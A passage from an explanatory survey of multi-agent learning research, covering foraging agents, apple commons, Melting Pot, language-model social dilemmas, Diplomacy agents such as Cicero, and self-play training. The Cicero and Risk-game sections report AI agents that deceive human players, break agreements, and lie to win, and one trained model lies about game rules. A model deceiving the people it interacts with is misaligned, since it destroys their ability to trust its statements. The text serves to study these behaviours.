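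The total number of points was not fixed, since the food never ran out and a group could earn anything up to 9,600 points per trial (eight feeding places for 1,200 units of time). While feeding places were free, a light could help a latecomer without reducing anyone else's food. Only the number of breeding places was fixed, at 200, and each robot had 999 competitors for them, so lowering one neighbour's score did very little for its own rank, as in the relative-reward calculation for large groups. The concealment therefore probably arose mainly because a crowd reduced a robot's own feeding time.

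### Apples and a beam that removes rivals

These robots could withhold signals about food, but they could not attack each other. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) describes a game called Gathering, in which agents can attack. Two agents move around a grid and earn 1 point for each apple they collect. Each apple grows back after a set delay. An agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a set time. Hitting a rival earns no points, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself.

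Each agent had its own neural network and learned by Q-learning for 40 million steps. The researchers measured aggression by how often an agent fired while both agents were in play. Agents became highly aggressive when apples grew back slowly or a hit removed the rival for a long time, and much less so when apples were plentiful or removal was brief. These differences appeared early in training, and when further learning changed aggression, it almost always increased it.

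Larger networks were also more aggressive. An agent can collect apples while almost ignoring its rival, but it has to track the rival's movements to hit it, and a larger network learns this more easily. In Wolfpack, a second game in the same study, two wolves earn more by catching prey together. Hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone, and larger networks did it more, so the study does not show that more capable agents are generally more hostile.

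Agents that gave more weight to future rewards also fired more, because firing takes time but lets the agent collect more apples later. When apples were very plentiful, even these agents did not learn to attack, since neither agent could have collected all the apples alone.

Gathering is not a fixed-total game, and the scores show why. Let $R$ be what each agent earns when both are peaceful and $P$ what each earns when both are aggressive. When an aggressive agent meets a peaceful one, let $T$ be the aggressive agent's score and $S$ the peaceful one's. If the total were always $K$, two agents playing the same way would split it evenly, so

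$$R=P=\frac K2,\qquad T+S=K=2R.$$

Leibo and colleagues call a game a social dilemma only if $R>P$, $R>S$ and $2R>T+S$, and agents have at least one motive to attack: greed ($T>R$) or fear ($P>S$). A fixed-total game fails the first condition. They played policies trained with plentiful apples against policies trained with scarce ones, and most of the settings that met the conditions were prisoner's dilemmas, in which both motives are present. Fighting therefore reduced the total reward, since a removed agent collects nothing and a new apple appears only after the old one is picked.

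The amount of food that fighting wastes should depend on scarcity. If one agent can collect nearly every apple alone, removing its rival mostly transfers the rival's share to that agent. The game is then close to zero-sum, and the agents fought most in such conditions.

### A commons that agents can exhaust

In Gathering, apples grow back no matter how many the agents take. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) made regrowth depend on how many apples remained nearby.

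| Apples left nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| None | 0% | No regrowth before the game restarts |

An agent that takes the last apple in a patch gains 1 point, but the patch produces no more apples for the rest of the 1,000-step game. When an agent had a small map to itself, it learned to harvest sustainably. In a group, an agent that holds back may just leave the apple for another agent. Agents could again fire a beam, which this time removed any agent it hit from the game for 25 steps.

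Individual scores say little about how such a group is doing, so the researchers used four measures:

- **Efficiency** is the total number of apples collected per step.
- **Sustainability** is the average time at which agents collect their apples. Steady collection throughout the game gives about 500, while collecting everything at a steady rate in the first half gives about 250.
- **Peace** is the average number of agents in play, not removed by a beam.
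- **Equality** is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. For $N$ agents with scores $R_i$, it is

$$E=1-\frac{\sum_i\sum_j |R_i-R_j|}{2N\sum_i R_i}.$$

Equality is 1 if all four robots in a group collect the same amount, 0.67 if they collect 6, 3, 2 and 1 units, and 0.25 if one robot collects all 12 units.

Training went through three phases. For about 900 games, the agents wandered, collected apples and learned not to use the beam. They then became so good at harvesting that they stripped the map, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. From about game 1,500, they learned that hitting a rival with the beam left more apples for themselves. They first used the beam when apples were scarce, then also when apples were plentiful, and peace declined steadily. Yet efficiency and sustainability recovered to slightly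 above their original levels.

Fighting helped the group because it kept some of the harvesters out of the game, which gave the apples time to grow back. With the beam disabled, harvesting remained much less sustainable. As in Gathering, the total harvest was not fixed, but here fighting increased it instead of reducing it, because overuse was the greater danger. This benefit depends on removal being brief and harmless, as it was for these agents, which always came back uninjured.

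Even so, the agents fought more than was good for the group. The researchers compared groups in which different numbers of agents used the beam. Late in training, an agent did better by using it whatever the others did, so at equilibrium everyone used it. But the group collected the most when seven agents did not use it.

In another experiment, only one of twelve agents had the beam. It took over a small territory, kept the others out and harvested sustainably inside it. The others exhausted most of the rest of the map and collected fewer apples. When all the agents had beams and the researchers added walled regions with a single entrance, outcomes became much less equal, because the first agent to learn to guard an entrance could keep most of the apples for a long time. The others eventually caught up if the regions were equally rich, but never did if one region was richer. On maps with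 several entrances or no inner walls, learning first gave no such advantage.

Nobody had programmed the agents to defend territory. Each had its own reason to do so, because an agent that controls a patch gets the later harvest from any apple it leaves unpicked.

### Spreading out instead of fighting

Agents can also respond to scarcity by going elsewhere. In *Neural MMO*, Suarez, Du and colleagues (2019) built a world modelled on massively multiplayer online games and trained up to 128 agents in it at once. An agent earns 1 point for every step it stays alive. It starts with 32 units each of food and water, uses one of each per step, and begins to lose health when either runs out. Water is unlimited. A forest tile provides 5 units of food, then has a 2.5% chance of growing back at each step. Agents can also attack, and each point of damage transfers one unit of food and one of water from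 the victim to the attacker.

More competitors led agents to explore more of the map. Suarez and colleagues also divided agents into as many as eight populations, each with its own network, and the populations tended to settle in different areas. When the researchers put agents from different runs into one world, those trained in larger groups consistently lived longer.

The agents' total food intake is not fixed in this world, because crowding leaves some food uneaten. A tile takes 40 steps on average to grow back, so it can supply at most 5 units per 40 steps, and an agent needs at least eight tiles to live on foraging alone. The number of tiles limits how many agents the world can feed, but an agent that moves to unused tiles raises the total by feeding itself without taking food from anyone.

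The designers influenced this result by deliberately making close combat too powerful. Whoever struck first won, so agents had a good reason to keep their distance. Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that populations separate clearly only where meeting others is a disadvantage. They ran the exploration comparison on one fixed map, but on randomly generated maps groups of all sizes explored well. The populations specialised mostly in where they lived, and there was little evidence that they had learned different skills. Still, many agents avoided one another even though they had a direct incentive to rob each other. Avoidance needs spare land, which neither Gathering nor the crowded food source in the robots' arena provided.

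### Testing foragers with unfamiliar neighbours

Agents that have learned to share food with their training partners may not know how to act around other agents. Melting Pot, a set of tests from DeepMind, checks for this. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021), agents train in 21 games and then face more than 80 test situations, most of them with unfamiliar co-players. Three of the games are versions of the apple commons. The apples are in the open in the first version, in rooms that one agent can defend in the second, and in rooms that take two agents to defend in the third.

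The researchers trained an agent directly on each test situation for its own reward, expecting its score to be a rough upper limit. In the open commons, these agents did not get the highest scores, because the test required restraint and they had learned to maximise their own harvest.

Agents rewarded for the group's average score did worse in the tests, on average, than selfish ones. In some games where cooperation was risky, the two kinds had similar scores in training, but the agents with shared rewards did little better than random movers in the tests. In training, they had never met a partner that took advantage of them. But in Clean Up, where berries don't grow unless someone spends time cleaning a river, only agents with shared rewards learned to do significantly better than random movers.

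Melting Pot has since grown to over 50 games and 250 test situations. A contest based on it attracted 23 teams, and *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analysed their entries. The top entries were more likely to do well in situations where cooperation was not needed, and the winner had written rules by hand for particular games. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an agent cooperates. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) found that some Melting Pot games are not genuine dilemmas. For the genuine dilemmas, it estimates how much of their reward agents must share before selfish learning leads to good results for the group.

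### Do language models start out more cooperative?

The agents described so far started with random weights. Language models have already learned about sharing and fairness from human writing, and this knowledge might protect them from the same outcomes.

Results are mixed when researchers instruct language models to play without training them on the game. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) notes that in GovSim, where models share a renewable resource such as a fishery, most groups failed to preserve it. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) found that models in a simulated foraging world shared food when it was plentiful. Under extreme scarcity, only larger models became aggressive, attacking others at rates of more than 80%. This behavior resembles that seen in Gathering, but these models had not learned to attack from a reward for food.

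*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) let five models govern a fishery by moving resources, penalising excessive catches or expelling members. These powers raised the whole group's survival rate by 22.5 percentage points when there was enough for everyone, but gave no advantage when there was not. Groups can also do badly without aggression. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara and Namchittai (2026) tested five leading models on tasks such as sharing a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. Groups did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody, even if the agents could communicate.

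Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models on social dilemmas. In their main game, Trust-and-Split, two models divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each model privately receives a hand: rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the model with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each model sends one message, then both state how many coins they want. If the requests total more than ten, each model receives coins in proportion to its request. Both models then see each other's hand and request before the next round.

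If the models are truthful and all ten coins go to the one for which they are worth more, they earn 100 points in total, an average of 50 each. If both always request all the coins, each gets five, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5.

The researchers trained models from several families with ordinary reinforcement learning, rewarding each model for its own points. All of them ended up greedy. The models in the main comparison averaged exactly 27.5, losing 45% of the possible reward because of their greed. The same happened in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, even though the models had been more cooperative before training.

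When the greedy models played copies of themselves, they were honest about their hands but still asked for all the coins. A model trained against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model set to reason only briefly, sometimes lied. For example, it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this, which reinforced the lying.

### A remedy based on reciprocity

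Piche and colleagues' remedy, Advantage Alignment, changes how training credits each action. An advantage is the amount by which an action's result beats the average. Ordinary training reinforces an action according to the agent's own advantage, $A^1_t$. The new method adds a second term:

$$A^1_t+\beta\gamma A^2_t\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k.$$

Here $A^2_t$ is the other agent's advantage, and the sum is over the agent's own past advantages, with recent ones weighted most. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the new term, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly the weight on past advantages decays. Training reinforces actions that help the other agent if recent rounds have gone well for the agent, and actions that hurt the other agent if they have gone badly.

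Suppose $\beta=\gamma=1$, and an action is worth −1 to the agent and +2 to the other agent. If the agent's past advantages add up to +1, the credit is $-1+2=+1$, and training reinforces the generous action. If they add up to −1, the credit for that action is $-1-2=-3$, while an action worth −1 to the agent and −2 to the other agent gets $-1+2=+1$. The method therefore trains agents to harm others even when this also harms themselves, but only after things have gone badly for them. In practice, it produced something close to tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

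The table gives average points per round in Trust-and-Split. "Cooperative" models were trained on the sum of both players' rewards, and "reciprocal" ones with Advantage Alignment.

| First model | Second model | First model's points | Second model's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative | Cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Reciprocal | Reciprocal | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Cooperative | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
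| Reciprocal | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Reciprocal | Cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Training on summed rewards works almost perfectly until a greedy model joins the group, the same weakness that Melting Pot exposed. The reciprocal models gave up some reward when playing each other but lost little to greedy ones. They also took some advantage of models that always cooperated, so they had not simply learned to be fair. A new selfish learner trained against a fixed reciprocal model learned to cooperate, because greed no longer earned it more reward.

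The remedy is not yet reliable. Two of the eight training runs in Trust-and-Split still produced greedy agents, and all three attempts with a model from another family, Olmo 3, ended with the model producing malformed text. Training also requires both agents' rewards, which competing companies might not share, though the finished model can run without them. All the games had two players, so an agent always knew whom to punish. In a larger group such as the apple commons, taking more in response to one greedy agent would also hurt everyone else.

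## Diplomacy and other contests with more than two players

Two players in a zero-sum game can never both gain by helping each other, but when there are three players, two of them can both gain at the third's expense. This gives those two a reason to make promises to each other and sometimes a reason to break them.

### Why equilibrium play stops being safe

In a game called Odd One Out, three players each show heads or tails. If one player's choice differs from the other two, that player gets 1 point and the others get nothing. If all three choices match, each player gets a third of a point. The points always add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum.

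In one equilibrium, every player tosses a coin and averages a third of a point. Unlike an equilibrium policy in a two-player zero-sum game, tossing a coin does not guarantee a player that average. If the other two agree that one will show heads and the other tails, the coin-tosser always matches one of them and the other wins, so the two allies average half a point each. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Anthony and colleagues, 2020) points out that von Neumann's minimax theorem has no general counterpart for more than two players.

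Forming an alliance can be a social dilemma, like the contest over apples in Gathering. Suppose one player always shows heads, while players A and B learn. The table gives A's points, then B's.

| | B shows heads | B shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| A shows heads | 1/3, 1/3 | 0, 1 |
| A shows tails | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

If B shows heads with probability $y$, A averages $y/3$ from heads and $y$ from tails. Tails is therefore three times as good for A unless B never shows heads, and the same is true for B. Learning pushes both towards tails, where the stubborn player wins every time. If each instead showed heads with probability $p$, each would average

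$$\frac{p^2}{3}+p(1-p),$$

which is highest at $p=3/4$ and gives each player 3/8 of a point. When Hughes and colleagues simulated two policy-gradient learners in this position, the learners moved towards always showing tails and earning nothing.

Greed can stop players from cooperating in Odd One Out, but fear can have the same effect. In a game called Matching, the odd player gets nothing and the other two share the point. Two learners facing a stubborn player could earn half a point each by both choosing the opposite side. They copied the stubborn player instead and got a third each, because a learner that switches sides alone gets nothing.

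Of 1,000 randomly generated games with three players and two actions, 54% contained an alliance dilemma for at least one stubborn policy. Such dilemmas clearly don't require specially designed payoffs, though we can't infer from this result how common they are in larger games.

### Contracts between learners

Hughes and colleagues also tested learning agents in Gifting, a longer game. Three players each start with five chips of their own colour. On each turn, a player gives one of these chips to another player or throws it away. Whoever has the most chips at the end gets 1 point, which is split if players tie. Two players who swap chips can beat the third and get half a point each, but each would do better by accepting the other's chip and throwing its own away.

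Three ordinary learners soon threw away all their chips and tied for a third of a point each. When the researchers replaced one of them with a program that copied one of the other two, the copied learner began giving it chips, and the two shared the win. The learners could respond to a partner that returned favours, but they did not learn to return favours among themselves.

The researchers then added contracts. On each turn, an agent could name a partner, an action it wanted from that partner and an action it promised in return. If two agents made matching offers, the game forced both to comply. Two agents with this option consistently shut out a third that lacked it. When all three had it, they competed for partners and threw away fewer chips.

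In a second version, an agent had six steps to do what it had promised and lost 1 point if it failed. This was harder to learn because agents act almost at random early in training, so they break their contracts and learn never to sign any. The researchers had to push agents into signing random contracts until the agents were competent enough to keep them. The agents first agreed to throw chips away and only later to swap them.

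The contracts let two agents trust each other, but the excluded player paid for it, as customers do when sellers agree to fix prices.

### Teams with a shared reward

Agents don't need contracts if the designers fix the alliances in advance and give teammates the same reward, as in hide-and-seek. No agent can then gain by betraying a teammate, and the contest is again zero-sum between two sides.

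In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues trained a population of agents to play soccer with simulated physics. The agents first moved randomly, then chased the ball, and later showed evidence of cooperation. They also received simple extra rewards, which the training process adjusted automatically. These rewards did not themselves encourage cooperation, yet the agents learned teamwork over long stretches of play.

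In 2019, Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind reported similar results for capture the flag, played in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Teams of two tried to take the flag from each other's base. The researchers trained 30 agents together, with changing partners and opponents. The agents learned to defend their base, follow teammates and wait in the enemy's base for the flag to return. In a tournament with 40 people, the agents won more often than strong human players, and participants rated them as more collaborative than human teammates.

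Both experiments combined a shared reward with a rival team, so we can't tell how much of the cooperation came from each. They do show that agents can cooperate within groups when the reward between groups is zero-sum. The capture-the-flag agents could also work with people they had never trained with, perhaps because defending a base helps almost any partner.

### Diplomacy without human examples

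In the board game Diplomacy, seven players representing European powers form and break alliances as they compete for supply centres on the map. A player wins by controlling 18 of the 34 centres. Each player starts with three or four, so some centres have no owner and players can at first expand without taking from anyone. Once every centre has an owner, a player can gain one only if another player loses it.

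If the survivors agree to a draw, a common scoring rule gives player $i$, who has $C_i$ centres, a score of

$$\frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}.$$

Three survivors with 16, 10 and 8 centres would score 61%, 24% and 15%. The scores always add up to 100%, so seven equally good players average 14.3%.

All players in Diplomacy submit their orders at the same time. A unit can move, hold its position or support another unit, including one that belongs to a different player, and support lets a unit overcome resistance. A player therefore usually needs a neighbour's help. In the full game, players negotiate in private before each move, but their agreements are not binding. The "no-press" version does not allow messages.

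In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) used self-play to train an agent called DORA on the no-press version, without any human games. A player often has more than $10^{20}$ possible actions per turn, so DORA's network proposes a short list of actions, and the program looks for better ones by changing the orders of neighbouring units. It then uses a regret method related to the one used in poker to compute an approximate equilibrium among the listed actions, and trains its networks on the result.

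In a two-player version, France against Austria, DORA averaged 87% over 26 games against top human players, or 78% after correcting for luck. Even in this version, it was vulnerable in the same way as KataGo, and an agent trained to beat it won 90.5% of the time. The seven-player results were very different. In the table, SearchBot is an earlier program built on human games, and the "human-started" agent learned from human games before improving through self-play.

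| One player | Six opponents | Average score of the one player |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-started agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started agent | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA dominated when its copies filled the other seats but scored less than an equal share among players with human habits. Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this to the need to coordinate. Two players attacking a third must agree on which unit attacks and which one supports it, and the support order must match the attack exactly. Either arrangement works if both players expect it, but an agent that has learned one fails among agents that have learned the other.

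The two runs of DORA provide the best evidence for this. They used the same method, yet each did badly among copies of the other, so lack of skill is an unlikely explanation. The researchers tested the seven-player version only against programs, so how it would have done with people is less certain.

A follow-up, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), trained agents by self-play but kept their play close to that of humans. One of them, Diplodocus, still approached alliances unusually. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), it played Germany, traditionally a land power, mainly as a naval power. Zijlstra, an expert player who has borrowed from its style, avoids its full German opening because it depends heavily on one ally.

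### Broken agreements and sanctions

DeepMind researchers gave no-press agents a simple way to negotiate. In Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, two agents could agree either not to attack each other on the next turn or to make a specific pair of moves. They judged each possible deal by simulating what would follow, and looked for one that maximised

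$$(u_i-d_i)(u_j-d_j),$$

where $u$ is an agent's estimated chance of winning with the deal and $d$ its chance without one. If both agents have a 14% chance without a deal, one that gives them 16.5% each is better than one that gives them 18% and 15%, because $2.5\times2.5$ is more than $4\times1$.

When agreements were binding, agents that could agree on exact moves won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that could not communicate. The researchers then let some agents break agreements. A "conditional deviator" assumed that its partner would keep the deal and chose its best move, even if that move broke the deal. These deviators won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their agreements.

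The researchers tried two defences. One type of agent refused all further deals with a player that had broken one. The other, a "sanctioning" agent, spent the rest of the game maximising its own chance of winning minus the deviator's. It used this relative reward only against players that broke agreements. When most players were sanctioning agents, deviators won less often than sanctioning agents did.

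Finally, the researchers tuned a deviator to do as well as possible among six sanctioning agents. It kept its agreements until breaking one would bring a large enough gain and the other players were too weak to retaliate effectively.

| | Non-aggression deals | Exact-move deals |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of first betrayal | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a betrayal | 101 turns | 110 turns |
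| Extra wins compared with sanctioning agents | 1.7% | 1.0% |

An agent that kept 99.8% of its agreements may have been honest only because breaking them rarely helped it win. It won more than half of the few games in which it broke one. Human players also often keep their promises until a decisive betrayal late in the game.

Kramár and colleagues found that the sanctions were not completely stable either. Punishing a deviator sets back the agent that does it, and that agent could gain by leaving the punishment to others or by breaking agreements itself.

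### Cicero

Meta's Cicero was the first agent to reach human-level performance in the full game of Diplomacy, where players negotiate in ordinary language. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports its results in 40 online games against 82 people who did not know they were playing a program. Cicero's average score was 25.8%, while its opponents averaged 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

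Cicero combined a planner with a language model. The planner predicted a policy $\pi_i$ for each player by assuming that the player wanted to do well but would stay close to typical human play, $\tau_i$:

$$U_i=u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,\tau_i).$$

Here $u_i$ is the player's expected result, given the other players' policies $\pi_{-i}$. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy departs from human play, and $\lambda$ sets how much that matters. The human policy took account of the conversation so far. Cicero then produced each message as follows:

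1. The planner chose Cicero's move for the current turn and a plausible move by the recipient that would help Cicero.
2. The language model wrote messages to fit those moves.
3. One filter removed messages that made the planned moves less likely. In a test, it caught 65% of the messages that contradicted the plan.
4. Another filter removed messages that would lower Cicero's expected score, such as a warning to a player it was about to attack.
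5. The planner recalculated after every message, and at the end of the turn Cicero played its latest plan.

Bakhtin and colleagues also tried to make Cicero honest. It learned which moves went with which messages from human conversations in which an automatic check had found no lie about the player's orders. They concluded that its dialogue was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", and Meta AI presented honesty as one of Cicero's strengths.

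But this design still allowed Cicero to mislead people. It could hide an attack by not mentioning it, or promise a move it planned to make and then change its plan without telling anyone.

### Did Cicero deceive people?

In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) called Cicero "an expert liar", citing messages from its games. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then promised to support England if anyone invaded the North Sea, and told Germany once England believed this. In another game, Cicero was absent for ten minutes because its servers had failed, but it said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

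Cicero had already made the agreement with Germany before the North Sea promise, so a change of plan cannot explain the promise. But Park and colleagues' description of it as "premeditated" may be too strong. Cicero's planner considered the effects of messages on the current turn only, and it took its assumed moves for later turns from a model that imitated people. Cicero may therefore have produced a typical human assurance without planning the betrayal. This would still be deception by Park and colleagues' definition, which covers any systematic production of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) similarly classes Cicero as deceptive in its effects, even though its designers had aimed for honesty.

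Estimating how often Cicero misled people requires more than a few striking messages. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 new games between Cicero and paid human players, who knew that at least one opponent was a program. Cicero won 20 of them. The humans recorded their planned moves before each negotiation and marked every message they sent or received as true or false. The researchers also used software to compare promised moves with actual ones.

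| | Cicero to humans | Humans to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Messages followed by a broken commitment | 0.76% | 1.5% |
| Messages the recipient thought were lies | 14.4% | 7.1% |
| Successful attempts at persuasion | 10.9% | 21.1% |

Cicero broke commitments about half as often as people did, yet people suspected it of lying twice as often as they suspected one another. Their suspicions were unreliable, since they correctly identified only five lies by other humans. They also lied in about 5% of their messages to Cicero, compared with 2% of their messages to one another.

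These figures weakly support Bakhtin and colleagues' description of Cicero as "largely honest". Only about half of the broken commitments the software flagged were real, and it could not detect a false offer of a general alliance, the kind of deception that matters most in Diplomacy. So Cicero probably broke specific promises less often than its human opponents but still told some clear lies.

Cicero's messages may also have contributed little to its success. In 180 games between copies of Cicero, exchanging meaningful messages instead of random ones added at most about 0.2 supply centres to a player's result, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Copies of Cicero may have less to gain from talking than people do, but Jonathan Gratch raised the same doubt in USC ICT's *AI learns the art of Diplomacy*.

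Cicero is weak evidence that rewarding victory teaches an agent to lie. Its planner learned through self-play, while its language model learned from nearly 13 million messages between human players. The reward for winning affected what Cicero said mainly through the choice of plans and a filter that removed messages likely to hurt its position.

### What language models have added

Since 2025, researchers have been able to have general language models play the full game of Diplomacy without special training, using software described in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025). In that study, larger models played best. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) reports that an earlier model, OpenAI's o1, did much worse at Diplomacy when it could negotiate.

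Newer models readily unite against a third player. *SocialGym* (2026) describes elimination games in which a model can call on the others to vote a player out. After such a call, the others cast 65% of their votes for the named player, compared with 24% expected by chance. The learners in Odd One Out never learned to coordinate this way, but they had no language and no human examples to learn from.

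O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, tested six models in a four-player game of conquest based on Risk. Each player has a secret goal of capturing two regions of the map, and agreements are not binding. Humans won 41.5% of their games, Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6% from the same starting positions, and the six models averaged 22.0%.

Judging by its private reasoning, Gemini sent a deceptive message in 31.2% of its negotiations, compared with 20.2% for the models as a group. Yet it kept 77.7% of its agreements, while humans kept 65.4%. Much of its deception would therefore not have shown up in a count of broken agreements.

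The researchers then changed the models' instructions and measured how often they won.

| Change | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22.2% |
| No negotiation | 12.3% |
| Only one negotiating partner | 16.7% |
| Bargain more aggressively | 30.9% |
| Seek more support from opponents | 30.9% |
| Deceive when necessary | 32.7% |

None of these models learned from the results of the games. But if developers rewarded models for winning such a game, training could reinforce deception, which raised the win rate. It could also reinforce tougher bargaining, which worked almost as well.

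Researchers have also begun to train language models on Diplomacy. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to choose moves, and it outperformed Cicero with 1.5% as much training data. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a 235-billion-parameter model on the full game, including negotiation. The model gained 1 point for each supply centre it captured and lost 1 for each it lost, with a bonus of 0.2 for every centre above its starting number. It also earned 0.02 for each message sent before a move, so 50 messages earned as much as capturing a centre, excluding the bonus.

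One of the two large training runs improved the model's play. Yan and colleagues found that the model extended rewarded behavior to similar actions that earned nothing. They also tested whether training had changed how often the model offered pacts to players it was planning to attack. An automated judge was not significantly better at distinguishing early games from late ones when told to look for such offers. However, the judge was given only short extracts, and a betrayal in Diplomacy can take many turns to prepare.

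## Language models trained by games and debates against themselves

Yan and colleagues trained a language model on Diplomacy to make it better at Diplomacy. Other researchers use competition for other ends, hoping that a model that learns to beat itself at tic-tac-toe will also improve at mathematics, or that two models arguing against each other will help a judge find the truth. Unlike a game, whose rules determine the winner, a debate depends on a judge who can be wrong.

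### Three games and one model

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on three text games: tic-tac-toe, three-card Kuhn poker and Simple Negotiation. In Simple Negotiation, two players trade goods such as wheat and bricks, which are worth different amounts to each player. A trade can benefit both players, but the reward was zero-sum in all three games, with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

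The same model plays both sides. On each turn, the program shows the model the state of play and which player it is, and the model writes its reasoning and then a move. After the game, training compares each player's result with a baseline. It makes everything that player wrote, including the reasoning, more likely if the result was better than the baseline and less likely if it was worse. The reward depends only on the result, so training favours good reasoning only if it helps to win.

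### Why each role needs its own baseline

The baseline is the result that a player would normally expect. In self-play the average over both players is always zero, but the two roles are rarely equal. Moving first helps in tic-tac-toe, for example, and slightly hurts in Kuhn poker. Liu and colleagues therefore kept a separate running average $b_{G,p}$ for each game $G$ and role $p$, and trained on the difference $A$ between the result $R_p$ and that average:

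$$b_{G,p}\leftarrow 0.95\,b_{G,p}+0.05\,R_p,\qquad A=R_p-b_{G,p}.$$

By the end of training, the first player was winning 62.4% of self-play games. If we treat all the games as a single game and ignore draws, the first player's baseline is $0.624-0.376$, or about 0.25, and the second player's is about −0.25.

| Role | Credit for a win | Credit for a loss |
|---|---|---|
| First player | +0.75 | −1.25 |
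| Second player | +1.25 | −0.75 |

With a shared baseline of zero, every win would count as +1 and every loss as −1. Training would then reinforce most of what the model wrote as first player, good or bad, because that player usually wins. These effects cancel out over many games, but they add noise to each update.

Without the separate baselines, the updates became erratic and the model's written reasoning gradually shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, until the model simply answered "bet". Its score on mathematics benchmarks fell from 35% to 12% at around step 150 of 400. Self-play offers little protection against this collapse because the opponent has stopped reasoning too. With separate baselines, the reasoning stayed at 1,300 to 1,500 characters.

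### Gains on mathematics and general reasoning

The table gives average scores for one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on eight benchmarks. Six test mathematics, one tests graduate-level science and one covers many subjects.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0% |
| Kuhn poker against a fixed Mistral model | 29.6% |
| Kuhn poker against a fixed Gemini model | 33.4% |
| Copying 25,000 winning games played by a larger model | 39.7% |
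| Self-play on Kuhn poker | 43.4% |
| Self-play on all three games | 44.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with known answers | 46.0% |
| The same mathematics training, then self-play | 47.9% |

Self-play on three simple games helped almost as much as training on mathematics, and it still helped a little when done after the mathematics training. Three repeats with different random seeds gave nearly the same average. Doubling the number of copied games produced no further improvement.

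The gains were much smaller for models already trained to follow instructions or reason at length. Three base models without this training gained 8.0 to 10.5 points, while three models with it gained about 1.4 to 2.0. Before self-play training, Qwen3-4B-Base's games lasted 1.7 moves on average. Even Kuhn poker takes at least two, so the model was probably losing many games by making invalid moves. Some of its improvement may therefore have come from learning to carry a task through to a valid answer, which would help on almost any benchmark.

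### Why would poker help with algebra?

Liu and colleagues suggest that models learn habits of reasoning from games that also work in mathematics. They used GPT-4.1 to look for recurring habits in 290 games of Kuhn poker and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model being trained worked through separate cases in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. It looked for patterns in 35% of the games and 45% of the solutions, and calculated expected values in 78% and 28%, respectively.

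This is weak evidence for transfer. Mathematicians work through cases whether or not they play poker, so similar percentages do not show that the habit came from the games. Expected values understandably appeared less often in the solutions, since few mathematics problems call for them.

The fixed opponents provide a better test, because the model trained against them played the same poker game but did not improve on the benchmarks. Liu and colleagues conclude that self-play helps by providing an opponent that keeps improving, while a model facing a fixed opponent only learns to exploit that opponent's weaknesses. They cite the model's win rate, which rose from 0% to 62.5% against the fixed Gemini model but stayed at 50–52% in self-play. But self-play keeps the win rate near 50% whether or not the model improves, and the rising win rate against Gemini could mean only that the model got better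 at poker. The benchmark scores support their conclusion more strongly, though only for one game and two opponents.

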